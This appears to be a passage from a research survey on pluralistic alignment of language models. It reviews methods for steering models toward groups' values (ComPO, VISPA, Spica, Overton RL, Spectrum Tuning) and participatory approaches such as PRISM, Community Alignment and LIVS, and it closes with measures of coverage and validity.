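The simplest method is to name the value or group in the prompt. In one prompt from *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the model is instructed to select the response that strongly demonstrates care. It is then shown a solved example in which someone asks how to force her husband to make friends, and the correct choice is to have a serious conversation with him, not to announce a break-up. The model then has to apply the same value to a new question about whether to end a relationship amicably.

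A model steered by a group label has to infer most of what the group thinks. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a demographic phrase may trigger an exaggerated association, and that a single word in the prompt may outweigh the rest of the condition. A label also doesn't specify how opinions are distributed within a group.

A value profile is a written description of what a person seems to care about, inferred from that person's judgments. The dissertation builds profiles with an autoencoder, a system that compresses information, in this case into ordinary text, and then tries to reconstruct it. A profile might describe someone who puts family duty above career but distrusts rules that allow no exceptions. A model would then predict the person's other judgments from that description. The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the original judgments, and people can read a profile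 and object to it, which they can't do with a list of weights.

Prompts become less reliable when they combine conflicting values. A model prompted for both stimulation and tradition, for example, may follow one value and neglect the other. *PICACO*, a 2026 paper, calls this problem the "Instruction Bottleneck".

### Examples that a group has rated

A developer can also show the model what a group's members chose. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model infers the pattern from them with no change to its weights. Systems usually retrieve the stored examples that most resemble the new question. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spica* that resemblance alone ignores how groups differ.

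Spica keeps a bank of scenarios with the groups' ratings. It takes differences between groups into account when it retrieves examples, then puts them into a prompt designed for this purpose. If a user asks whether a chatbot should joke about a funeral, for instance, the most similar scenario may be one that every group rated the same way, which shows nothing specific to the target group. A slightly less similar scenario on which the groups disagreed sharply would be more informative.

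In the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues report that all groups benefited from this method. Retrieval that ignored groups could still match aggregated values, but it worked less well for groups with divergent values. The method needs ratings from each group, which limits the communities one can name.

In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) retrieve value profiles of demographically similar people instead of rated examples, and report better results than earlier methods on six regional datasets. The method needs no ratings on the topic at hand, but it assumes that people with similar demographics have similar values. However, clusters of people who judge alike predicted judgments far better than demographic groups did.

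### Training with a community's name

*ComPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) changes the model's weights. It adds the name of a community to every training example, so that one model learns a different policy for each community. The model learns π(y | x, r), where r is the name of a subreddit (a Reddit forum), instead of π(y | x).

The training data came from upvotes. The researchers counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but had at least twice as many upvotes, because earlier comments are visible for longer and so collect more votes. This produced about 1.37 million comparisons from 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality.

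The team first trained Llama 2 7B to write the preferred comments, and then used direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(chosen | x, r) / π_ref(chosen | x, r)] − β log [π(rejected | x, r) / π_ref(rejected | x, r)] ).

The loss falls when training raises the chosen comment's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the rejected comment's. Because the subreddit r appears in every term, training on the same pair of comments can favor one comment for r/Conservative and the other for r/askliberal.

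GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. It preferred ComPO's answers to those from the same training without subreddit names in 55% of cases for gender and sexuality, 60% for politics and 62% for history. When the trained model was given the name of a random subreddit from the same topic, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written under the right name, so it had learned something specific to each community. Adding the names only in the first training stage made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain came from training on the comparisons.

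In a smaller test, human judges preferred ComPO 46.5% of the time and the version without names 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%. But the researchers could not recruit enough actual members, so the judges were mostly predicting what a community would like. About 58% of them used the subreddit at least occasionally, and non-members browsed it for five to ten minutes before judging.

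Within each subreddit, ComPO still averages members' preferences. Reddit does not publish individual votes, so a minority's preferences within a forum disappear from the data, as they do in pooled training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their base model was also weak. Of ComPO's answers, 14% were marked as gibberish by at least one judge, compared with 19% of its rival's. A current assistant that is simply told the subreddit's name might do better than either.

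### Steering internal activations

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in a text into a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is writing. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make the model express chosen values without retraining it.

The system starts with 31 values. They include ten basic values from psychology, such as security and tradition, along with cultural dimensions, moral theories, safety concepts and ideas such as karma and honour. For each question, a language inference model scores how relevant each value is, and the system keeps the top six.

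To find the direction that corresponds to a value, the researchers had a model write pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other opposing it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart from their activations h:

P(h) = σ(w · h + b).

The list of numbers w points from texts that oppose the value towards texts that express it. Scaled to length 1, it becomes the steering direction v = w / ‖w‖. During writing, the system replaces h with h + εv and chooses the smallest ε that brings the probe's confidence up to a threshold P₀. If the confidence starts below the threshold, solving for ε gives

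ε = [ ln( P₀ / (1 − P₀) ) − (w · h + b) ] / ‖w‖.

The system does not push a text that already expresses the value strongly. It applies the push in the middle layers of the network, because changes to late layers can make the writing unstable.

Steering towards several conflicting values at once dilutes them all, so VISPA generates a separate comment for each of the six values. A general model then uses the comments in the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism. VISPA keeps much of the modular structure but replaces six trained models with one model steered six ways. The steered model must have open weights, but the general model can be closed. On the team's hardware, selection took 6.6 seconds per question and the six comments took another 37 to 46 seconds.

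VISPA also selects some values far more often than others. In the coverage tests, "harmfulness" was among the top six values for 66% of situations, while Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of community, and the concept of face each appeared in less than 1%. In one example, about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the benchmark listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA chose benevolence, harmfulness, justice, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and achievement, none of which refers directly to property or the environment.

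Six values drawn at random did nearly as well on coverage, trailing the selected ones by an average of two percentage points across six general models. Replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered coverage much more. With Llama 3 8B as the general model, coverage fell from 30.7% to 12.3%, below the plain model's 18.9%. The researchers did not test a model with the same six values named in its prompt, so it is hard to say how much changing the activations adds.

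### Training one model to set out several views

The methods so far respond to a chosen condition or produce several comments to be merged. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes how to train a single model to present several views in one answer without special instruction.

The training data consist of social situations, each with a list of reference perspectives that a language model generated and people later reviewed. Many of these perspectives repeated one another, so the team removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives where fewer than five remained. This raised the share of situations without redundant perspectives from 48% to 91%.

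The model first learns a fixed format from examples: a list of perspectives, followed by a summary for the user. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer:

- coverage = reference perspectives matched / all reference perspectives
- uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the answer / perspectives in the answer
- reward = coverage points (up to 1.5) + uniqueness points (up to 0.3) + format points (up to 0.2).

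For each situation, the model writes several answers. The algorithm subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of their rewards. It then makes answers that scored above average more likely.

The team trained a model to give similar texts a high score and used it to decide whether two perspectives match. Linking each perspective in the answer to its nearest reference caused errors, because several could be linked to the same one. Suppose perspective 1 scores 0.9 with reference A and 0.6 with reference B, while perspective 2 scores 0.85 with A and 0.8 with B. Both would be linked to A, so B would look uncovered.

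The team's procedure accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match and their similarity is above a threshold. It then removes both and repeats the search on what remains. Here it pairs perspective 1 with A first, which leaves perspective 2 free to match B. If perspective 2 repeated perspective 1, its similarity to B would probably be below the threshold, and it would add no coverage. The procedure also masks words taken from the question, because shared wording makes unrelated arguments look alike.

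Uniqueness points discourage repetition within an answer. Without them, coverage barely changed, but answers kept getting longer during training, and the share of distinct perspectives fell from about 98% to 90% or 91%. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage made the perspectives slightly more distinct but reduced the main score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five references.

The table shows the main results. The first test uses situations from the same source as the training data and measures how well answers match the references. OP-Bench, an outside benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how well answers cover the viewpoints on social and political questions.

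| System | Same-source test (0–100) | OP-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with this method | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained with this method | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |

The trained small models did much better on both tests than the same models given instructions. Their advantage over other systems is less certain, partly because they had been trained on the same kind of situation and reference list. On OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 with a plain instruction came first. The trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Modular Pluralism by 19% on the first test but scored below it on the second.

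This training does little to encourage the model to include real minority views that its reference lists omit, because those views earn no coverage points. The reward also doesn't penalise the model for including a distinct perspective that nobody holds. The researchers acknowledge that the original data may favour the values of majority groups.

### Training for a spread of answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) instead aims for a model whose answers vary as they should when many answers are possible. It considers three abilities that ordinary assistant training can damage: adapting to a pattern shown in the prompt, producing a wide range of valid answers, and giving each answer at the right frequency.

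The training collection, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 datasets. In each task, the model must infer from the prompt what kind of source to imitate. For example, it might have to predict a person's next rating from several earlier ones, or one member's answer from a description of the population. The model trains on what the source actually produced.

Predicting real outputs encourages a spread, whereas maximising a score tends to concentrate answers. If 70% of a population answers A and the model gives A probability p, its average prediction loss is

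−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A model that always answers A would pay a very large penalty whenever the real answer was B.

According to the dissertation, the method improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. *Spectrum Tuning* also claims that its method is the first to match populations' answers better than models with no assistant training do, a harder standard than beating an ordinary assistant. However, a model can learn how often a group gives each answer only from data that record this, and a user who asks once still sees only one answer.

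### Comparisons with community models

VISPA is the closest comparison with Modular Pluralism because it uses the same tasks and general models. On the VITAL health benchmark, VISPA covered more of the listed values than Modular Pluralism with all seven older general models, by 6 to 22 percentage points. It also covered more than the one-sentence instruction to be diverse, which Shetty and colleagues had tested on the same models, although the difference was only two to three points on five of the seven. Human judges preferred VISPA's answer in 65% of 100 comparisons and Modular Pluralism's in 34%.

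VISPA's lead in steering depends partly on the wording of the prompts. One task is to judge whether a value supports an action. A version of VISPA with ten fixed values and Llama 3 as the steered model beat Modular Pluralism on this task for all seven general models when it used open-ended prompts, but for only three when it used the original multiple-choice wording. The Modular Pluralism scores came from earlier papers, so that method was not tested with the new prompts.

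On the general-purpose tests from 2024, with Llama 2 13B as the general model, VISPA covered 30.3% of values. This is well above the 22.2% that Modular Pluralism covered in the rerun, but barely above the 29.4% that the Modular Pluralism paper reported.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the health tests with two newer general models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. The VISPA figures here use Llama 3 8B as the steered model:

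| Test | General model | Plain | Modular Pluralism | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values covered | Gemma 3 | 32.4% | 19.7% | 37.8% |
| | Qwen3 | 23.0% | 25.6% | 38.2% |
| Correct judgments of whether a value supports an action | Gemma 3 | 72.5% | 46.2% | 63.1% |
| | Qwen3 | 57.1% | 40.4% | 59.2% |
| Correct predictions of a group's survey answer | Gemma 3 | 60.6% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| | Qwen3 | 67.4% | 48.1% | 57.4% |
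| Distance from target answers, moral dilemmas (lower is better) | Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.259 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.167 |
| Distance from survey answers (lower is better) | Gemma 3 | 0.386 | 0.275 | 0.327 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.349 | 0.287 | 0.257 |

Modules no longer have an advantage for steering. Plain prompting beat Modular Pluralism on all four steering tests, by 14 to 26 points, and beat VISPA on three of them. A comment from a weaker model seems to make steering worse when the general model can already reason from the value or group in question. Modules no longer clearly improve coverage either, since Gemma 3 did much better without them and Qwen3 only slightly worse.

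Modular Pluralism still matched frequencies better than the plain models in all four tests, and it also beat VISPA with Gemma 3. This gives developers who need a realistic spread of answers some reason to combine several sources. But part of the gain can come from averaging over any varied set of comments, and with Qwen3, VISPA achieved larger gains using a single steered model.

These newer models are still small. None of the studies pairs community models with a leading commercial system and compares the result with that system alone. The community models may also be outdated. The tests in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* combined Qwen3 14B with community models still based on Mistral 7B. Better community models might make the modular approach more competitive, especially if they were trained on material that general models have never seen.

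### Moving towards the group's answers

A model that changes its answers when a user names a group is steerable in one sense, but the change may go in the wrong direction. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that separates movement from fidelity. Let P₀ be the model's answers without the condition, P_g its answers when steered to group g, and H_g the group's measured answers. With D as a measure of distance, such as total variation, the test calculates

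Δ_g = D(P₀, H_g) − D(P_g, H_g).

A positive result means that steering brought the answers closer to the group's. A negative one means that the default was better.

Suppose a survey asks residents over 65 about car-free streets, and a developer tries two prompts that ask for their view. The figures are invented:

| | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Keep current access | Distance from default | Distance from residents | Δ |
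|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents over 65 | 30% | 40% | 30% | | | |
| Default model | 60% | 30% | 10% | | 0.3 | |
| Prompt 1 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

Prompt 1 replaces the residents' divided opinions with a stereotype, and a model that ignored their age would have represented them better. Prompt 1 would still rank first on a test that measured only responsiveness, because it changes the answers far more.

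The same subtraction works for other interventions. In the health tests with Qwen3, EthosAgents' personas increased the distance from survey answers from 0.349 to 0.389, for a Δ of −0.04. Modular Pluralism reduced it to 0.287, for a Δ of +0.062.

An average improvement isn't enough to establish fidelity. Wu and Bodhwani want the improvement to persist when the condition is reworded, and steering to leave unrelated abilities unchanged. They also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a faithful model should hardly change its answers to them. ComPO's experiment with wrong names checks that the condition matters, but its judges estimated which answer a forum would upvote rather than comparing the model's answers with a measured distribution of members' views.

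The formula also requires measured answers from the group to calculate H_g. There may be no survey for a value such as care or a role such as hospital administrator. In that case, researchers need other evidence, such as judgments from people who hold the value or do the job.

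## Communities that supply and govern the behaviour

Researchers can check a steered model only against the people it is meant to represent. Advocates of participatory design want those people involved much earlier, partly because the other designs require so much guessing about what they think. Researchers chose the communities and texts for Modular Pluralism, and language models wrote the perspectives for EthosAgents and Cultural Palette, so in each case an outsider decided what the community's view was. A forum's most active posters may write most of its text without being typical of its readers, and people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Community members are the most likely to notice the resulting errors.

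The argument also rests on authority. A lawyer who correctly guesses what a client wants still has no instructions from the client. It holds that members should likewise decide what counts as their community's view, which texts and judgments developers may use, and when the model's behaviour changes. Timing matters because a model that fits a congregation today will stop fitting if the congregation revises its position on divorce, and outsiders may not notice the revision.

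A good survey can correct a developer's guesses, and it reaches people who would never attend a meeting. But whoever runs the survey chooses the questions, and respondents can't stop a release.

### Many local norms

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest argument for local behaviour. Its writers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. Much alignment work relies on this assumption implicitly. Leibo and colleagues think it is optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate in geometry, and probably false, since many disagreements survive education, information and time to think.

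People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, yet they live side by side because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise contain the conflict. A losing party may accept a judge's ruling as valid without agreeing with it. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an AI system should fit the norms of the setting it works in. A blunt assistant may seem honest in one place and rude in another, and no single degree of bluntness suits both. Leibo and colleagues want designers to base the system's behaviour on its context, let communities customise it, keep adapting it, and divide authority over it among many centres (polycentric governance).

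They are less convincing when they extend the argument to facts by claiming that standards of evidence also depend on culture. A health assistant, for example, can't let local custom determine the safe dose of a drug. But they still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible values, and the second kind is enough to make the case for local customisation.

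The argument also leaves open who should do the fitting, since a company could study local norms and adapt its own model. Members are also imperfect guides to their own norms. Leibo and colleagues note that people often can't tell an important rule from a silly one, because breaking either brings the same disapproval. A community that writes down its norms may therefore omit some that it depends on, which is a reason to have members judge particular answers as well.

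### Where people can take part

Members can enter the process at several points, and each leaves the developer with different decisions.

| What members do | Power it gives them | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Write norms | They raise issues in their own words | Turning norms into training, and ranking norms that conflict |
| Rate answers | They raise or lower the scores of answers they see | Choosing the answers, and combining the ratings |
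| Choose which answers people rate | They bring a missing view into the comparison | Choosing the training method and the weight of each rating |
| Set weights | They decide how much each group's judgments count | Drawing up the list of groups, and supplying the general model |
| Control release and revision | They can block a version or reopen a decision | Supplying the general model, unless members run that too |

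In STELA, an example of norm writing, researchers hold deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to obtain norms for alignment, according to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). Members can question one another's reasons and wording. Voting on short statements, the main activity in Collective Constitutional AI, doesn't allow this. The result is still a set of norms, and a developer decides whether to train on it.

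The same paper describes Samiksha, a project in which community members and health experts together create the categories and judgments for testing health chatbots. This gives members a different kind of influence, because they decide what counts as a failure. A developer can ignore the result, but can no longer claim success by a standard it chose itself.

### Rating answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and values, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They then had up to six conversations with language models on topics they chose. The researchers asked for two ordinary conversations, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that divides people in their community or country.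 Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

The result was 8,011 conversations with 21 models from late 2023. Because each rating links to a pseudonymous profile, researchers can see who disagreed with whom, which they can't do with pooled datasets. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. But everyone took part in English through an online work platform, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which left little room to set out several views.

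Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how much it matters who decides. They drew a panel of participants, found the model with the highest average rating in that panel, and calculated how well this model suited other people:

welfare of group G = average rating that members of G give to the panel's favourite model.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the American data, all-male panels produced worse outcomes for the population than panels drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white participants produced better average outcomes for the population than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off.

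No model satisfied most people either. When participants saw the most popular model's answer beside those of three randomly chosen other models, they ranked it first only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Views that no answer on offer contains

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater has to pick the least unsuitable, and the dataset records that choice in the same way as a vote for an answer the rater liked.

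Training has the same gap, because a reward model learns only from the answers that raters compared. It could give the religious reply a very high or very low score and fit the data equally well. In practice, the score depends on how closely the reply resembles answers the raters saw. Adding more raters or using separate reward functions for each group would not help.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how serious the problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, one from each end of a scale of values and a balanced one. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

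The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices spread widely over both scales in every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores lay within the models' range. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant preferred the default Llama answer, so this figure does not measure the share of people whom the models satisfy.

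Developers usually get candidate answers by having a model answer the same prompt several times independently. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

To address this, the team had one model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, although the instruction named neither.

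To test whether this improves training, Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers written together by one model. GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent answers beat the original model only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the jointly written answers won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates but doesn't show that people who hold a given value would recognise it in the answers.

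The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices. In the first turn of each conversation, three candidate responses came from the new method and one was a default Llama answer.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave ratings | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
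| Prompts that at least ten people judged | none | 2,582 |

The overlap in the last row lets researchers measure disagreement about a single prompt. The larger number of comparisons per person helps methods that group people by their choices.

Raters in Community Alignment still did not control which answers they saw. A language model selected the values that the wider set of answers would reflect and wrote the answers, and traditional answers were still missing from 40% of the sets in the coverage test. Raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and they could use these explanations to point out a missing answer, but they would have more power if they could write that answer themselves.

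### What developers do with the ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of who gives ratings with the effect of how developers process them. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in total. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did.

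The team then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. A lower emotional awareness score doesn't show that a model serves Black or conservative users worse, because the scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness rather than those users' own.

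The developer's choices had larger effects. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while reducing the same ratings to yes or no gave 0.198. The treatment of disagreement mattered even more:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
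| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority rating is 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's. A developer can therefore recruit a balanced group and then lose much of the benefit when combining their ratings, a step that participants never see.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their results support a narrower claim, because averaging the ratings merges people's views and still did about as well as keeping every rating. Part of the benefit may come from recording how strongly people felt. The unanimous set was also small, because raters agreed on only about one answer in seven. The experiment measured toxicity by a single standard, so it can't show whether any group's values were preserved.

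### Updating as preferences change

Even careful ratings go out of date as values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built a capable AI in 1956, aligned it with the values of the time, and put it into wide use. That AI would now hold society to moral views that most people have abandoned. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift is expensive, so Freedman proposes a cheaper procedure.

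Like SharedRep-RLHF, it learns shared components from many people's comparisons. Its components are a few reward functions v₁, …, v_K. But it fits weights to each person instead of each group, so person n's reward function R_n combines the shared functions using the weights w_n1, …, w_nK.

When a request arrives, the language model writes several possible answers. A jury of these personal reward functions ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Years later, new participants judge a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the shared functions fixed, estimates only the newcomers' weights, and adds the newcomers to the pool of jurors. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights.

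Language models tend to write near-duplicate answers, which can split a vote. Suppose five of nine jurors want a traditional answer and four want a modern one, but the model has written two almost identical traditional answers. If three of the five rank one of these first and two rank the other first, the modern answer wins a simple count with four votes. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices, so the remaining traditional answer wins by five to four.

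Freedman tested the procedure on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The sixteenth-century group was 75% traditionalists, who on average gave equality a weight of −1.0, and the twenty-first-century group was 70% progressives, who gave it 1.2. The outcome depended substantially on who sat on the jury and which voting rule it used. The test shows that the procedure's parts work together, but no real community has yet used it to revise a model.

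The fixed reward functions limit what newcomers can change. The difference between two answers in a person's eyes is

R_n(A) − R_n(B) = Σ_k w_nk × ( v_k(A) − v_k(B) ).

If each original function gives A and B the same score, their weighted scores are equal whatever the weights. A community therefore can't use reweighting to express a new concern on which the first participants never differed, such as whether an assistant remembers private conversations. Developers would have to learn new functions.

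Whoever forms the jury also decides how much weight different views get. In the test, Freedman drew equal numbers of jurors from each period. Freedman also proposes a sliding window that replaces older jurors with newer ones. A long window gives earlier generations a say over the present, while a short one makes the system follow recent opinion closely. If community members chose the window and the dates of new surveys, they would have real power over revision, but the procedure works equally well if a company chooses both.

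### Data ownership and consent

Control over data comes before all these decisions, but most people whose words train language models never had it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that developers include much of the web's text in training data without the writers' consent or even knowledge. Paid annotators agree to take part, but managers and clients often decide which values their labels should reflect.

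PRISM's participants gave informed consent, were paid £9 an hour and knew that they were contributing to research. But once a dataset is public, its contributors have little say over how it is used. Yuan and colleagues reused thousands of PRISM's questions for Cultural Palette, and Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's prompts but not the participants' choices. Both uses serve research, and neither required consulting the participants again.

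Individual consent also doesn't settle a community's claim. A member of a support group can agree to share her own messages, but they also show how the group talks about illness, and the other members haven't agreed to share that.

A system's design affects whether people can withdraw consent in practice. If a shared model has been trained on a community's texts, deleting the files does not remove their influence on the weights. A separate community model is easier to withdraw if the community holds the weights or can demand their removal under a contract. In Freedman's procedure, a developer can drop a person from the jury by deleting a short list of weights, but that person's comparisons may still have shaped the shared reward functions.

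### A layer between the general model and the application

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that people have little power over general models partly because those models are meant for any use. Nobody can say in advance who will be affected, or how, so participants have few concrete decisions to make. The paper calls this limit the participatory ceiling.

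They assess participation by its goal, who takes part, its form and what is at stake. On all four, they class ordinary comparison training as consultation, the weakest level. Participants compare answers according to goals set by the development team. Projects that collect rules from the public involve people more, but the stakes remain low because participants don't decide whether to build the model or what other data to train it on.

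The proposal uses terms from carpentry. The general model is the foundation, a particular application is the surface, and the proposal adds a "subfloor" between them to hold the shared data, tools, norms and governance for one field. In reproductive health, for instance, patients and clinicians could agree at the subfloor level on what a good answer about contraception must contain. A clinic building a fertility chatbot could then start from that agreement and consult its own patients on local matters. A single field is narrow enough for people to identify who should take part and which harms to expect, and participants don't have to repeat their work for every application.

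The subfloor is still built on a model that somebody else controls. Fine-tuned models inherit the general model's biases, and if a company replaces the general model, the field may have to repeat its tests. Suresh and colleagues accept that participation in the subfloor does little to change who controls the foundation model.

### What members control in existing projects

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes the LIVS study in Montréal, which gave communities an unusually large part in defining how an image model behaves. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped develop a dataset for picturing inclusive public spaces. Participants contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. The dataset contains 37,710 image comparisons organised by these criteria, and Mushkani used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model.

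Residents then judged the results in a workshop. Just over half of the 2,100 judgments (1,100) were neutral, while 700 favoured the fine-tuned model and 300 favoured the original. Mushkani argues that developers should treat this neutrality as a reason for further discussion rather than train the model to eliminate it. LIVS is a co-produced research project rather than a service that its members run. The organisations and residents shaped the criteria, the data and the evaluation, and the researcher carried out the training.

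AI Potluck, a project of the organisation Current AI, has a working chatbot and promises users more control. *Make AI Yours* presents its second alpha release with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that open-source contributors helped build the first version in seven weeks on Apertus, a Swiss language model with public data, training methods and weights. This openness lets a community inspect the model, adapt it and run its own copy without asking permission, so a company can't take the model away by changing its policy. The community would still need the skills and computers to run its own version. Openness doesn't by itself give users a vote on what goes into the next shared release, and the slogan isn't evidence that they have one.

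### Consultation without power

Critics of these projects object that consultation can make a company's decisions look like the public's while leaving the company free to do as it likes. Suresh and colleagues discuss this as "participation-washing". They draw on earlier work that contrasts one-off consultation with lasting relationships in which communities help decide whether a model should exist. Consultation appeals to developers because it can lend legitimacy to their choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, uses "legitimacy mechanism" for validating a model's constitution as the judgment of the wider community rather than of a few engineers.

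One reply is that limited participation still produces knowledge. PRISM showed that an all-white panel could improve the average outcome while harming everyone else, and critics can use that finding against a developer. But Kirk and colleagues themselves write that participation "remains thin", since the people whose feedback makes the training work seldom share in the profits. They add that participation requires listening to people as well as asking for their views.

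Leibo and colleagues suggest a more ambitious reply, because they see legitimacy as part of what holds a divided society together. People put up with decisions they dislike when they accept the process. However, consultation lacks the force of a court ruling, which binds even the government, because a company can usually disregard what a focus group told it.

Mushkani proposes making participation binding through public purchasing. A city that buys an AI system can write audits, limits on data use, periodic renewal and an end date into the contract, and residents can contest the system through the city. This works where a public body is the customer, but an online forum whose posts a company has copied has no contract to enforce.

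Transferring power to a community also raises the question of who within it exercises that power. In another of Mushkani's Montréal studies, 28 residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left real disagreement. Across his studies, people agreed less about whether a street was inclusive than about its visible features. A committee that settles such a question for everyone pools its members' preferences much as a developer would. Mushkani therefore proposes keeping a log of disagreements alongside a city's register of adopted values.

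## Do minority views appear in the answers?

A community that writes norms or rates answers still needs to know whether its views reach the people who use the model. To find out, researchers collect people's views on a question and look for them in the model's answers. They have mostly tested ordinary models, and much less often designs meant to keep several response modes.

### Coverage and validity

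Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for an answer that is meant to set out a range of views. Both start from the number of views that people hold and the model also expresses:

- coverage = shared views / all views that people hold
- validity = shared views / all views that the model expresses.

A developer can inflate either measure at the expense of the other. In the car-free streets example, where residents hold three positions, an answer that lists all three plus seven that no resident holds has 100% coverage but 30% validity. An answer that argues only for broad expansion has 100% validity but 33% coverage.

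Repetition also distorts validity. Suppose an answer argues for broad expansion in five different wordings and adds one view that nobody holds. Its validity is 83% if each wording counts as a separate view, but 50% once the researchers merge the repeats.

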